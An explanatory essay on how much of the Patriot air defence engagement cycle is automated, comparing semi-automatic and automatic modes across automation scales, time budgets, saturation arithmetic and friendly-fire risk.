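# Setting the level of automation in air defence: fast decisions and long-run overreliance

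## What an air defence crew decides, and how little time it has

Air defence protects people and places from attack by aircraft, drones and missiles. A ground-based system has a radar, launchers that carry interceptor missiles, a computer that links the two, and a small crew who watch the computer's displays and decide what to shoot at. The crew rarely has time to do all the work by hand, so the machine does part of it. The *level of automation* is how much of a given task the machine does, from offering information to acting without the crew's approval. The US Army was already debating where to set that level in the late 1970s, before any unit had received its Patriot system.

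Much of the public evidence about crews and automation concerns Patriot, a truck-mounted system that the US Army fielded in January 1984. It was meant at first for use against aircraft and later mainly against ballistic missiles, which climb under rocket power and then fall on their target at great speed. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot and similar systems. He outlines the Patriot decision cycle and shows where people take part in it.

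### One engagement from start to finish

An *engagement* is the decision to fire at something and the firing that follows. It begins when the radar, searching a sector of sky, detects an object. The computer then opens a *track*, a record of that object's position, speed and presumed type. From then on, the crew in the control shelter works from the track and doesn't see the object itself. A false track can look much like a true one.

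The computer next classifies the track by comparing its flight path and radar signature with those expected of aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Errors at this step contributed to the two 2003 incidents in which Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft.

Identification means deciding which side an aircraft is on, which even a correct classification as a fast jet does not settle. The system can send a coded radio query to the aircraft's transponder, but a transponder that doesn't reply may be broken, so people also use reports from other units, intelligence and word from a higher headquarters. According to the US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the track is then labelled unknown, friendly or hostile, and the hostile label opens it to engagement.

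When there are several hostile tracks at once, someone has to rank them and match each with a weapon. *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework for Threat Evaluation* (Truter, 2016) describes how software can do this and suggest the result to an operator. The software gives each track a threat value based on factors such as its distance, course and altitude. It then looks for the allocation of weapons that leaves the lowest total threat, which is the sum of each track's threat value multiplied by its chance of surviving. Suppose two tracks have values of 0.9 and 0.3, and the battery has one interceptor with an 80% chance of a hit. Firing at the more dangerous track leaves 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.48, while firing at the other leaves 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.96. The software would therefore suggest firing at the more dangerous track, but the calculation assumes that both tracks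 are hostile, and the result would be the same if that track were an airliner labelled hostile by mistake.

In *semi-automatic mode*, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in *automatic mode* it fires unless an operator stops it. These arrangements are generally called *management by consent* and *management by exception*, respectively, and formal scales of automation distinguish more levels. The rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a crew may shoot, apply in both modes.

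After the launch command, the interceptor leaves its canister, the radar picks it up, and the computer steers it towards the target until the interceptor's own seeker finds the target. The operator can still abort the missile while it is in flight.

The process is less tidy in practice than in this description. The system runs it for many tracks at once, and a late report can change a track's label after the crew has moved on to the next step.

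### Who sits where

A Patriot battalion normally has six firing batteries, according to *FM-44-15-1*, a 1987 US Army manual. Each battery fights the air battle from one manned post, the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The battalion directs the batteries from a similar shelter, the information and coordination central. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers about the work in these shelters. The posts are as follows.

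| Post | Place | What the person can see | What the person decides or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical control officer | Battery | Tracks from the battery's radar and the air picture that other units share | Judges whether a track is friendly and authorises fire |
| Tactical control assistant | Battery | The same tracks, with the state of launchers and missiles | Works the system and launches on the officer's word |
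| Communications operator | Battery | The state of the radio and data links | Keeps the links working |
| Tactical director | Battalion | Tracks from across the battalion and a status panel for every battery | Directs the batteries and passes on orders to engage or hold |
| Tactical director assistant | Battalion | The same displays | Handles the traffic about engagements |
| Air Force controlling authority | Above the battalion | The wider air picture | Grants or withholds permission to engage |

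According to Drzymala and colleagues, the tactical control officer's main job is "friendly protect", which means keeping the battery from shooting at its own side. An enlisted soldier does the launching. The training course for that job lasts almost 20 weeks, after which some graduates go straight to units already abroad (Fort Sill Tribune, *MOS 14E*, 2019). Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that one person sooner or later has to do two jobs at once, and they regarded this as part of the work.

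Nobody in this chain sees everything. The battery crew is closest to the individual track, but higher echelons have most of the information about who else is flying. In White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, Lieutenant Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer, said her crew depended heavily on higher echelons to tell them what was a threat and to stop them firing at friendly aircraft or false tracks. The battalion and brigade directors have a voice circuit for identification, and their assistants use another for engagements. Since 2003 the final decision to fire has been made at a still higher level, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force kept the authority over any Patriot shot.

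That chain is long on paper but can look very short during an attack. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after most of the people there had left. Two Patriot batteries and roughly 44 American soldiers remained, according to Caine (2025) in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*. The oldest soldier was a 28-year-old captain, and the tactical director was a first lieutenant of 25 or 26. The launcher crew turned a key that handed control of the missiles to the lieutenant's shelter, and the soldiers waited.

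### The time budget

How long such a crew has to think is a matter of simple arithmetic:

time for human thought = (D − F) / v − m − c

Here D is the target's distance when the radar detects it, F is its distance at the last useful moment to fire, v is its speed, m is the time the machine takes to process the track, and c is the time communications take. F is well above zero because the crew has to fire early enough for the interceptor to reach the target.

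Some invented round numbers illustrate the formula. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is detected by radar at 100 km, and the last useful shot is at 40 km. The aircraft covers the 60 km between in 240 seconds. If the machine needs 10 seconds and communications take 20, the crew has 210 seconds, or three and a half minutes, which is enough to call the battalion, get an answer and ask again.

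A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second covers the same 60 km in 40 seconds. The machine and the communications still take 30 seconds, which leaves the crew 10 seconds to decide. The missile is six times as fast as the aircraft, but the crew has only a twenty-first of the time it had for the aircraft, because the 30-second overhead is the same in both cases.

Even 10 seconds is generous, because a faster target usually has to be intercepted sooner, which moves F outward. If the last useful shot at the missile comes at 70 km, the window is 20 seconds and the decision budget is minus 10 seconds, so nobody has time to consider that shot after detection. People have to decide about it beforehand, when they choose the mode and the conditions for firing. Missiles also seldom arrive alone. If four arrive together, the original 10 seconds allows only 2.5 seconds for each.

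The formula also shows two ways to give the crew more time. One is earlier warning, which raises D. The other is shorter communications, which help far more against the missile than against the aircraft. Cutting them from 20 seconds to 10 doubles the time available for the missile and adds about 5% for the aircraft. However, the battery then hears less from the people who know which other aircraft are flying.

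Public statements give real-world figures of the same order. Foster said operators may have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage. Caine said the crew at Al Udeid had about two minutes. That crew had been receiving warnings since the morning, so it did not have to use any of that time to consider whether an attack was likely.

### What the operator brings to those seconds

A person can do a good deal in ten seconds if they already understand the air picture, but very little if they have to work it out from nothing. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has its own terms for this difference.

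The psychologist Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. For example, an operator notices a track turning, recognises an airliner joining its usual route and expects it to pass well clear of the battery. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) stress in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that situation awareness makes good performance more likely, but an operator who has it may still decide badly, and a good result does not prove that the operator understood the situation.

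*Sensemaking* is the active process of fitting ambiguous signs into an explanation and revising it as new signs arrive. If that airliner starts to descend when it should be climbing, the operator makes sense of the track by asking whether the aircraft is in trouble, off course or not an airliner at all. Drzymala and colleagues describe a similar skill, which they call interpretation and which involves talking to other crew members and higher command as well as reading the display. All of this takes time, and the crew has very little of it in the missile example above.

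The crew's job has changed as machines have taken over more of it. *Supervisory control* is work in which a person sets goals, monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed. A crew that puts its system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, then watches for a track that does not belong, is doing supervisory control. An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), also requires that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decisions about firing if supervisory control is to be effective. An operator who agrees to everything the system proposes does not meet that requirement.

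Watching an automated system for long periods is hard. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators abroad typically work for periods of 12 to 24 hours, nearly all of them uneventful. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The *out-of-the-loop problem* is slow or poor intervention by someone who has only been monitoring an automated process. For example, after nine quiet hours, an operator with ten seconds to act might spend eight of them working out which mode the system is in.

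*Overreliance* means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. A battery overrelies on its computer if it stops checking labels with the battalion because the computer has not been wrong all year. *Automation bias* is the narrower error of accepting a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence. An officer shows it by authorising fire on a "hostile" track without looking at the friendly transponder reply on the same screen. Hawley's 2007 report treats the two as one thing, but the distinction is useful because a crew can have a sound general opinion of its system and still accept one bad recommendation under pressure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

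Relying on automation is not a mistake in itself, and a crew can also trust its system too little. Hawley gives the example of a large missile attack in which operators restrict the automation so much that the attack overwhelms them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can fail to stop a real attack, or it can shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, describes a case of each. In the first, a Patriot computer that had run for a long time without a restart lost precision in tracking incoming missiles. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. In the second, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, lists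 two recent cases of friendly fire: an American cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026.

Designers must decide how much evidence a crew needs before firing. Requiring less evidence lets fewer attacks through but puts more innocent aircraft under fire. A better radar or more time can reduce both errors, but a crew with a given radar and ten seconds can reduce one only by increasing the other.

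An error rate that looks excellent in a test can be intolerable when nearly all the aircraft in the sky are friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. If crews and computers together had mistaken one sortie in ten thousand for an enemy, they would have fired on about four friendly aircraft in that period, compared with nine real missile attacks.

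The mode of operation determines what happens when nobody acts in time. In semi-automatic mode, if the operator is late or confused, the system does not fire and a real attack may get through. In automatic mode the system fires anyway, whatever the track turns out to be.

Designers must therefore decide how much of each step the machine should do, and whether a person must act to start a shot or to stop one. This setting has to work on two time scales. Within an engagement, it determines how the crew spends a few seconds and which error follows if time runs out. Over years of service, it determines how often soldiers practise judging a track for themselves and how used they become to the machine being right. The 15 serving operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed had an average of 2.9 years of Patriot experience, presumably most of it without firing in combat.

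## Scales that describe how much is automated

"More automation" in an air defence shelter can mean that the computer sorts more of the tracks, recommends a shot, or fires without waiting for a human response. Researchers have been building scales to distinguish such changes since the late 1970s. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are a useful test of these scales, because switching between them reverses who has to act at the moment of firing but changes very little before or after it.

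### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which covers undersea vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms a person controls from a distance. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over some of that work. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not.

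| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Finds the options, chooses one and gives the order |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Chooses and gives the order |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Chooses an action | Acts on the choice or doesn't |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out once it has approval | Approves or refuses |
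| 6 | Chooses an action and announces it before carrying it out | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | May hear about it |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | May hear about it |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the computer's advice becomes more definite. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission to act, and Patriot's modes belong here. From level 7 upward, a person can no longer affect the action, and the levels differ mainly in what that person is told about it.

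Management by consent, such as semi-automatic mode, is at level 5, and management by exception, such as automatic mode, is at level 6. Although the levels are adjacent, an operator who does nothing prevents the shot at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

The wording of level 6 has changed. In the 1978 list, the computer announces its choice in plenty of time for a person to stop it. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the person has only a restricted time to veto it. The 1978 condition was reasonable for undersea work. With one experimental manipulator of the period, the operator stored the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, watched the arm carry them out and could press a stop button at any moment. An incoming missile leaves much less time to intervene, so automatic mode often fits the later wording better.

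Patriot also lets the operator abort an interceptor in flight, so a person keeps some control after the machine has acted. The ten levels include a veto before the machine acts and a report afterwards, but no veto once it has acted.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in their 2000 paper by dividing the work into four stages, which follow a simple account of how a person gets from sensing to acting:

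- *Information acquisition* is sensing the world and filtering what comes in.
- *Information analysis* is combining that information into an assessment.
- *Decision and action selection* is choosing what to do about it.
- *Action implementation* is doing it.

Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high, and the levels can vary more or less independently. A hospital computer might diagnose a patient by itself and leave the choice of treatment to the physician, or the physician might make the diagnosis and let the computer choose the treatment.

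The ten levels describe choices, so they fit the third stage best, and a "high" level means something different at the other stages. At a low level of acquisition, the system points a sensor where the operator wants it, and at a high level it filters the data so that the operator sees only part of them. At a low level of analysis, the system might project a track forward along its course, while at a high level it combines several measurements into a single value or label. In implementation, the level is the share of the work that the machine does.

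Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance, simplified to two stages (assessment and decision). An assessment aid can show the pilot all nearby traffic (a low level of automation) or only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat (a high level). A decision aid can offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or it can order a climb and, in some designs, carry it out. The high-level display is quicker to read, but a pilot who sees only one aircraft cannot tell if the computer picked the wrong one.

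The Patriot modes look like this when set out stage by stage. The placements are a judgement based on public descriptions of the system.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | High. The radar searches, detects and follows objects, and the computer opens the tracks. People add reports by voice and data link. | The same |
| Analysis | High for classifying and ranking tracks. Lower for identification, where people can bring in outside evidence. | The same |
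| Choice | Level 5. The system waits for an operator to authorise the shot. | Level 6. The system fires unless an operator stops it. |
| Implementation | High. The computer steers the interceptor, and the operator can abort it. | The same |

Identification is the hardest entry to place, because how much people contribute depends on how long they have to ask other units. With ten seconds, they will mostly have to accept the system's label, in semi-automatic mode as much as in automatic mode. The effective level of automation in the analysis stage therefore rises as targets get faster, even if nobody changes a setting.

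### Who monitors, generates, selects and implements

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divides a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each of the scale's ten levels is a different allocation of these functions to the person, the machine or both. Endsley and Kaber designed the scale to fit many kinds of physical and mental tasks, and tested it with 30 people in a simulated control task.

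| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4 Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6 Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
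| 7 Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8 Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9 Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10 Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

On Endsley and Kaber's scale, semi-automatic mode comes closest to level 6, blended decision making, in which the machine picks an option and carries it out if the person consents, but the person may pick another. If the operator can only accept or refuse what the computer offers, level 7 is arguably a better fit. Automatic mode is level 9, supervisory control, in which the machine generates options, picks one and carries it out while the person watches and steps in if necessary. "Supervisory control" is also the ordinary term for this kind of work.

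Patriot's two modes are one step apart on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list and two or three steps apart on the 1999 list. The difference comes only from how finely each list divides the middle of the range. The same number can also mean different things. Level 6 is management by exception in the 1978 list but close to management by consent in the 1999 list, so a requirement for "level 6" that doesn't name the scale leaves open whether the system may fire on its own.

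Levels 6 and 7 also show why it is hard to rank allocations on a single scale. From level 6 to level 7, the machine takes over all of the generating but the person gets the selecting back, so whether level 7 is more automated is a matter of opinion.

Another weakness of the scale for air defence is that it has no separate column for analysis. Classifying a track has to count as monitoring, which is marked "both" at every level from 2 to 9. A designer who used only this scale could completely change the classification software, a source of error in the 2003 shootdowns, without affecting the system's level.

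### EASA's classes for AI

The scales above date from before machine learning was common in safety-critical equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation, has written one for AI. It is meant to help decide what evidence a manufacturer should provide before an AI system flies or directs air traffic. EASA has no authority over air defence, so placing Patriot on its scale is only an exercise, but it shows how much a system's level depends on the scale's wording.

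Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, set out six classes, from 1A to 3B. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency published a non-binding draft that adds level 3, "advanced automation", and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, describes the classes within each level, and some of the definitions differ from those of 2025.

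| Class | Definition in 2025 | Draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not listed | AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision |
| 1A | AI augments the person | AI sharpens what the person perceives |
| 1B | AI assists in deciding and selecting an action | AI helps the person choose, and the person decides |
| 2A | Person and AI cooperate | AI acts automatically towards the person's goal, and the person can override it at any moment |
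| 2B | Person and AI collaborate | As 2A, but person and AI pursue a shared goal |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person can override it | AI has full authority, and a person at a distance can step in when alerted |
| 3B | AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | No person takes part |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is class 1B for the decision to fire, because a person makes that decision with a machine's help. Automatic mode is harder to classify. Under the 2025 wording it is 3A, since the machine decides and acts and a person can override it. Under the 2026 draft it looks more like 2A, because the crew watches from the shelter the whole time and can intervene without waiting for an alert. The agency's conference paper, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), supports this reading, since its level 2 includes automatic decisions under human oversight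 and its level 3 is for operations with little or no human intervention in real time.

The change of definition moves automatic mode from level 3 to level 2. In the 2025 table, the test for 3A is whether a person can override the machine. In the draft, it is closer to whether a person is paying attention, which is harder to establish for a crew in the tenth hour of a quiet shift. If the operators look up only when an alarm sounds, automatic mode is 3A under the draft as well.

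### Ranking systems by degree of automation

With four stages and a level for each, comparing two systems becomes less simple. The *degree of automation* is a ranking that combines level and stage. Some writers use the term more loosely. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), for example, it is another name for the level of automation. In the stricter sense it rests on three postulates, each of which holds only if everything else about the two systems is equal:

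1. A higher level is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

A row of four numbers can describe each system, with one number for each stage from acquisition to implementation. 0 means manual, 1 means a low level of automation and 2 means a high level. On this coarse scale, semi-automatic mode is roughly (2, 2, 1, 2) and automatic mode is (2, 2, 2, 2). Automatic mode is higher at the third stage and equal at the others, so by the first postulate it has the higher degree of automation, and we don't need to weigh one stage against another.

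Under the second postulate, the same amount of help counts as more automation when it comes at a later stage. A tool that gives modest help with analysis, (0, 1, 0, 0), ranks below one that gives modest help with the choice, (0, 0, 1, 0). The reasoning is that suggesting what to do takes over more of the operator's job than only describing the situation. Real systems seldom automate the later stages without the earlier ones, so the more common comparison is between (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which the third postulate covers.

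The first and second postulates conflict when one system has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. In an invented example, the computer in battery A labels every track and the crew can't change the label, but the crew chooses the target without help, so battery A is (2, 2, 0, 2). In battery B, the crew labels the tracks by hand and the computer then suggests a target, so battery B is (2, 0, 1, 2). Battery A ranks higher under the first postulate because its analysis is at a higher level, but battery B ranks higher under the second because its computer has a part in a later stage.

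Adding up the numbers doesn't settle which system is more automated, because the numbers only give an order. The plain sums are 6 for A and 5 for B. If the choice of target counts three times, since that is where people get killed, A still has 6 but B has 7. Nobody has shown how large the step from 0 to 1 in choosing a target is compared with the step from 0 to 1 in labelling a track.

"More automated" therefore has a definite meaning when comparing Patriot's two modes, but not when comparing batteries A and B. A designer choosing between the batteries has to compare them stage by stage.

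### What "in the loop" and "on the loop" hide

Public discussion of automated weapons usually describes a person as *in the loop* if the machine has to wait for approval, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Both phrases refer only to the third stage.

Most of the engagement is over by the time that stage begins. In both modes the track already has a presumed type and a label, so an airliner mislabelled as hostile has that label in either mode. Semi-automatic mode gives the officer one more chance to catch the mistake, but how much this helps depends on whether the officer has any evidence that didn't come from the same computer.

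In another invented system, the operator studies radar returns with little filtering, works out what each aircraft is and then authorises a shot. Its row might be (1, 0, 1, 2). Patriot's semi-automatic mode differs from this system at two stages and from Patriot's automatic mode at only one. Sorting the three designs by the phrase "in the loop" would wrongly group the semi-automatic mode with the invented system, because the phrase describes the operator in both.

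EASA makes a similar point about civil aircraft in its conference paper, warning that placing a human in the loop is not enough. The agency wants that person to have a workable role, including training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. Requiring the machine to wait for approval does not guarantee any of these.

A single scale from human to machine control can also mislead, because it suggests that the operator always loses whatever control the computer gains. That is true of the decision to fire, which one or the other has to make, but it needn't be true of the earlier stages. For example, software that shows the transponder reply, the flight plan and the battalion's report together next to each track automates more of the analysis, and it also puts the officer in a better position to refuse a bad shot.

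### What the scales leave out

The time available for a veto can matter more than the level. In automatic mode, the aircraft that leaves a crew 210 seconds and the missile that leaves them ten are both level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the display. If the system must fire before anyone can react, the operator only learns afterwards that it has fired, so the same mode is level 7 in practice. A description such as "level 6 with ten seconds for the veto" would be more informative than the level alone.

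Levels also don't depend on how good the machine's information is. Two classification programs that do the same share of the work have the same level, even if one mistakes friendly aircraft for enemies a hundred times as often as the other. Two displays that give the same recommendation also have the same level, even if only one shows the reasons for it. The displays differ in what Wickens calls transparency, which means that the operator can see what the automation is doing, why, and from what raw data.

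The scales also omit the crew's skill, because a level describes only what the operator is allowed to do. In automatic mode, a soldier just out of training has the same veto as one with years of practice at reading an air picture, but may not recognise a track that should be vetoed.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treat two further design choices as separate from the level of automation. One is timing, since the level of any function can change during operation. The other is the *granularity of control*, which is how specific a person's instructions to the machine have to be. Suppose four missiles arrive together. An officer could authorise four shots one at a time, or approve a single plan that covers all four. Both are management by consent, but the single plan lets the crew spend all of their few seconds on one decision instead of dividing them among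 four. Approving the plan is also a much coarser decision, because if one of the four tracks is false, the officer approves a shot at it along with the rest.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the suggestion that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and Sheridan writes in his book that the 1978 levels were never intended as guidance for designers. Such models are still hard to do without as a vocabulary, because "semi-autonomous" could otherwise mean almost anything.

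Each of these scales describes a single person working with the system, but a Patriot engagement involves a whole chain of command. A system that fires only if a person approves is at level 5 whether the officer in the shelter decides alone or has to wait for permission from an Air Force headquarters. Waiting for permission uses part of the crew's few seconds for communications, and the person who approves has a wider air picture but is further from the track.

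## The case for letting the system fire unless the operator stops it

Supporters of management by exception argue that in some attacks, an officer who must approve every shot will approve too few or approve them too late, and the missiles that get through will kill people. This argument does not depend on a computer reading the air picture better than a trained officer. Hawley recalls that when the Army debated how to run Patriot before fielding it, some preferred automatic mode as the normal way to operate the system.

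### One missile and very little time

The case is easiest to make for ballistic missiles, which can leave a crew ten seconds or less to think. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used automatic mode, agrees that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step, and that it needs more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the system's first combat against ballistic missiles.

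Consent takes even longer when it has to come from somewhere else. After the second shootdown of 2003, the Air Force required its permission before Patriot could fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

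Supporters also say that under management by exception, people still decide whether to fire but do so earlier. Writing in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, defenders of autonomous weapons argue that talk of "loops" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. In their view, people exercise judgment when they authorise force, before the weapon is deployed. For an air defence battery, this would mean an officer who selects automatic mode has decided in advance to fire at every missile that meets the set conditions. That is reasonable if the officer knows what will be in the sky, as the crew at Al Udeid largely did after a day of warnings, but much less so if a damaged friendly aircraft comes home early by an unplanned route.

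Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, favour management by consent because it keeps the operator actively engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time is left.

### More targets than approvals

Drones are usually slower than ballistic missiles, so a crew may have a minute or more for each, but the crew may struggle when many arrive together.

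Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack lasts five minutes and targets appear at regular intervals. One officer needs 20 seconds to check a track and authorise a shot, so he or she can approve three shots a minute. The officer must finish each approval within 60 seconds of the target's appearance, or the battery can no longer intercept it. The officer always takes the oldest target that the battery can still stop, and the battery has enough interceptors for every target.

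| Arrivals per minute | Targets in five minutes | Approved in time | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 12 | 60 | 17 | 43 |

At six arrivals a minute, the officer approves the first five targets in time, but each waits longer than the one before. The officer doesn't reach the sixth in time, and from then on answers only every second target. Doubling the rate to 12 a minute produces no extra approvals, so all 30 additional targets go unanswered. In a long attack, the unanswered share approaches 1 − μ/λ, where μ is approvals per minute and λ is arrivals per minute. With three approvals and 12 arrivals a minute, that share is 75%.

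The officer could work faster, but clearing 12 targets a minute would leave only five seconds for each. Supporters of management by exception can fairly argue that a five-second approval is consent in name only, since the officer has time to read the computer's label and little else. A second officer would double the rate if the two could divide the work, but would not help against a single missile that leaves no time to decide. Approving targets in groups is a better answer, because an officer can usefully spend 20 seconds checking whether any friendly aircraft is near a cluster of ten drones, even without checking each drone.

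Automatic mode removes the limit of three shots a minute only if the crew lets the system fire without delay. An officer who puts every automatic shot on hold until he has checked the track can still fire only three a minute, as in semi-automatic mode. Hawley agrees that a saturation attack calls for a high level of automation, and describes operators who restrict it too much as supervising "too closely on-the-loop".

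Ukraine's air defence approval chain failed under load in early 2022. According to sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026), the country had inherited a Soviet system that sent radar data up to a command centre and orders back down. Russian jamming and the number of incoming threats overwhelmed it, and units waited for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors then began gathering their own data from sources including civilian flight-tracking apps and volunteers' group chats. They did not hand the decision to a machine, so the episode is better evidence against requiring approval from a distant command centre than against requiring human approval at all.

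### A simulation of the decision chain

Four master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) tried to estimate what automation would do for the whole chain of decisions in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*. They divided an engagement into 17 decisions, from collecting data to authorising a second shot. They then gave each decision a level on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale and ran the model 1,000 times for each setting.

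| Attack | Time available | Who decides | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone detected far away | 58.65 minutes | People make all 17 decisions | 1,000 |
| Hypersonic missile detected far away | 9.72 minutes | Levels chosen according to risk | 0 |
| The same missile | 9.72 minutes | Six of the decisions at higher levels | 1,000 |
| Hypersonic missile detected much closer | 1.51 minutes | The computer makes all 17 decisions | 835 |

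The two middle rows are the most useful for the argument. Jones and colleagues first fully automated the low-risk decisions and kept people in the dangerous ones. For the two they rated riskiest, checking where friendly forces were and selecting the attack option, the computer made suggestions and a person chose. Firing needed a person's approval. In every run, the missile landed before the attack option had been selected. The team then raised the level of automation for six decisions, including these three, so that the computer had to give the operator at most a chance to veto. Every run then succeeded, in 8.08 minutes on average. Saving enough time meant automating the decisions that the team had least wanted to hand over, and they concluded that defenders would probably have to accept more risk.

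However, the time savings in this model are assumptions, because nobody timed an operator. The team divided the drone's flight time of 58.65 minutes by 17 to get the time a person needs for one decision, 3.45 minutes. They divided the fastest missile's 1.51 minutes in the same way to get the computer's time, about five seconds, and took the times for the levels in between from an assumed curve. The people in the model responded to the drone in time because the team had given them roughly as long as the drone took to arrive. The apparent 97% saving from full automation is the percentage difference between the two flight times.

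The comparison also assumes a baseline crew with no automation. In a real Patriot battery, the computer already classifies and ranks tracks in semi-automatic mode, and the crew may have to complete its part in 30 seconds. Switching to automatic mode would save much less time than it does in the model, because most of the 17 decisions would take as long as before.

The model also leaves out the two hardest parts of the problem. It simulates one threat at a time, so it can't test the saturation argument, and it assumes that every detection is right and every interceptor hits. Jones and colleagues propose measuring human decision times and simulating several threats at once as future work. They also warn that too much automation could lead to overreliance. In their model, each decision in this chain would have to take about five seconds to stop the fastest missile. The model doesn't establish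 whether software can make those decisions correctly in that time.

### When the track is wrong

Firing quickly helps little if the object on the display is not a missile, and a busy crew may not catch the error. Suppose one of the 60 targets in the five-minute attack is a friendly aircraft with the wrong label. Even if the system held each shot until the last moment, the officer could check only 17 tracks, and with no hint about which label is wrong, would have a 28% chance of checking the aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the aircraft would survive if nobody checked it, but so would 42 or 43 real attackers.

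Supporters can answer that a defender has to compare the two errors. Let p be the probability that a track labelled as a missile is really a friendly aircraft. Let M be the number of people a missile kills if it gets through, and F the number of people on the aircraft. If an interceptor is equally likely to hit either, firing costs fewer lives on average than holding fire when

p < M / (M + F)

Suppose a missile would kill five people. If the aircraft that could be mistaken for it is a fighter with a crew of two, firing is the better choice as long as p, the probability that the target is the aircraft, is below 71%. If the aircraft is an airliner with 200 people on board, p has to be below 2.4%. The same classification software could therefore be good enough over an empty desert and far too unreliable near an air route.

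This reasoning treats killing one's own side as no worse than failing to save the same number of people, which many officers would reject. It also requires a value for p, which the crew doesn't have. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. An average error rate from tests is little help in such situations, because p may be much higher than the average.

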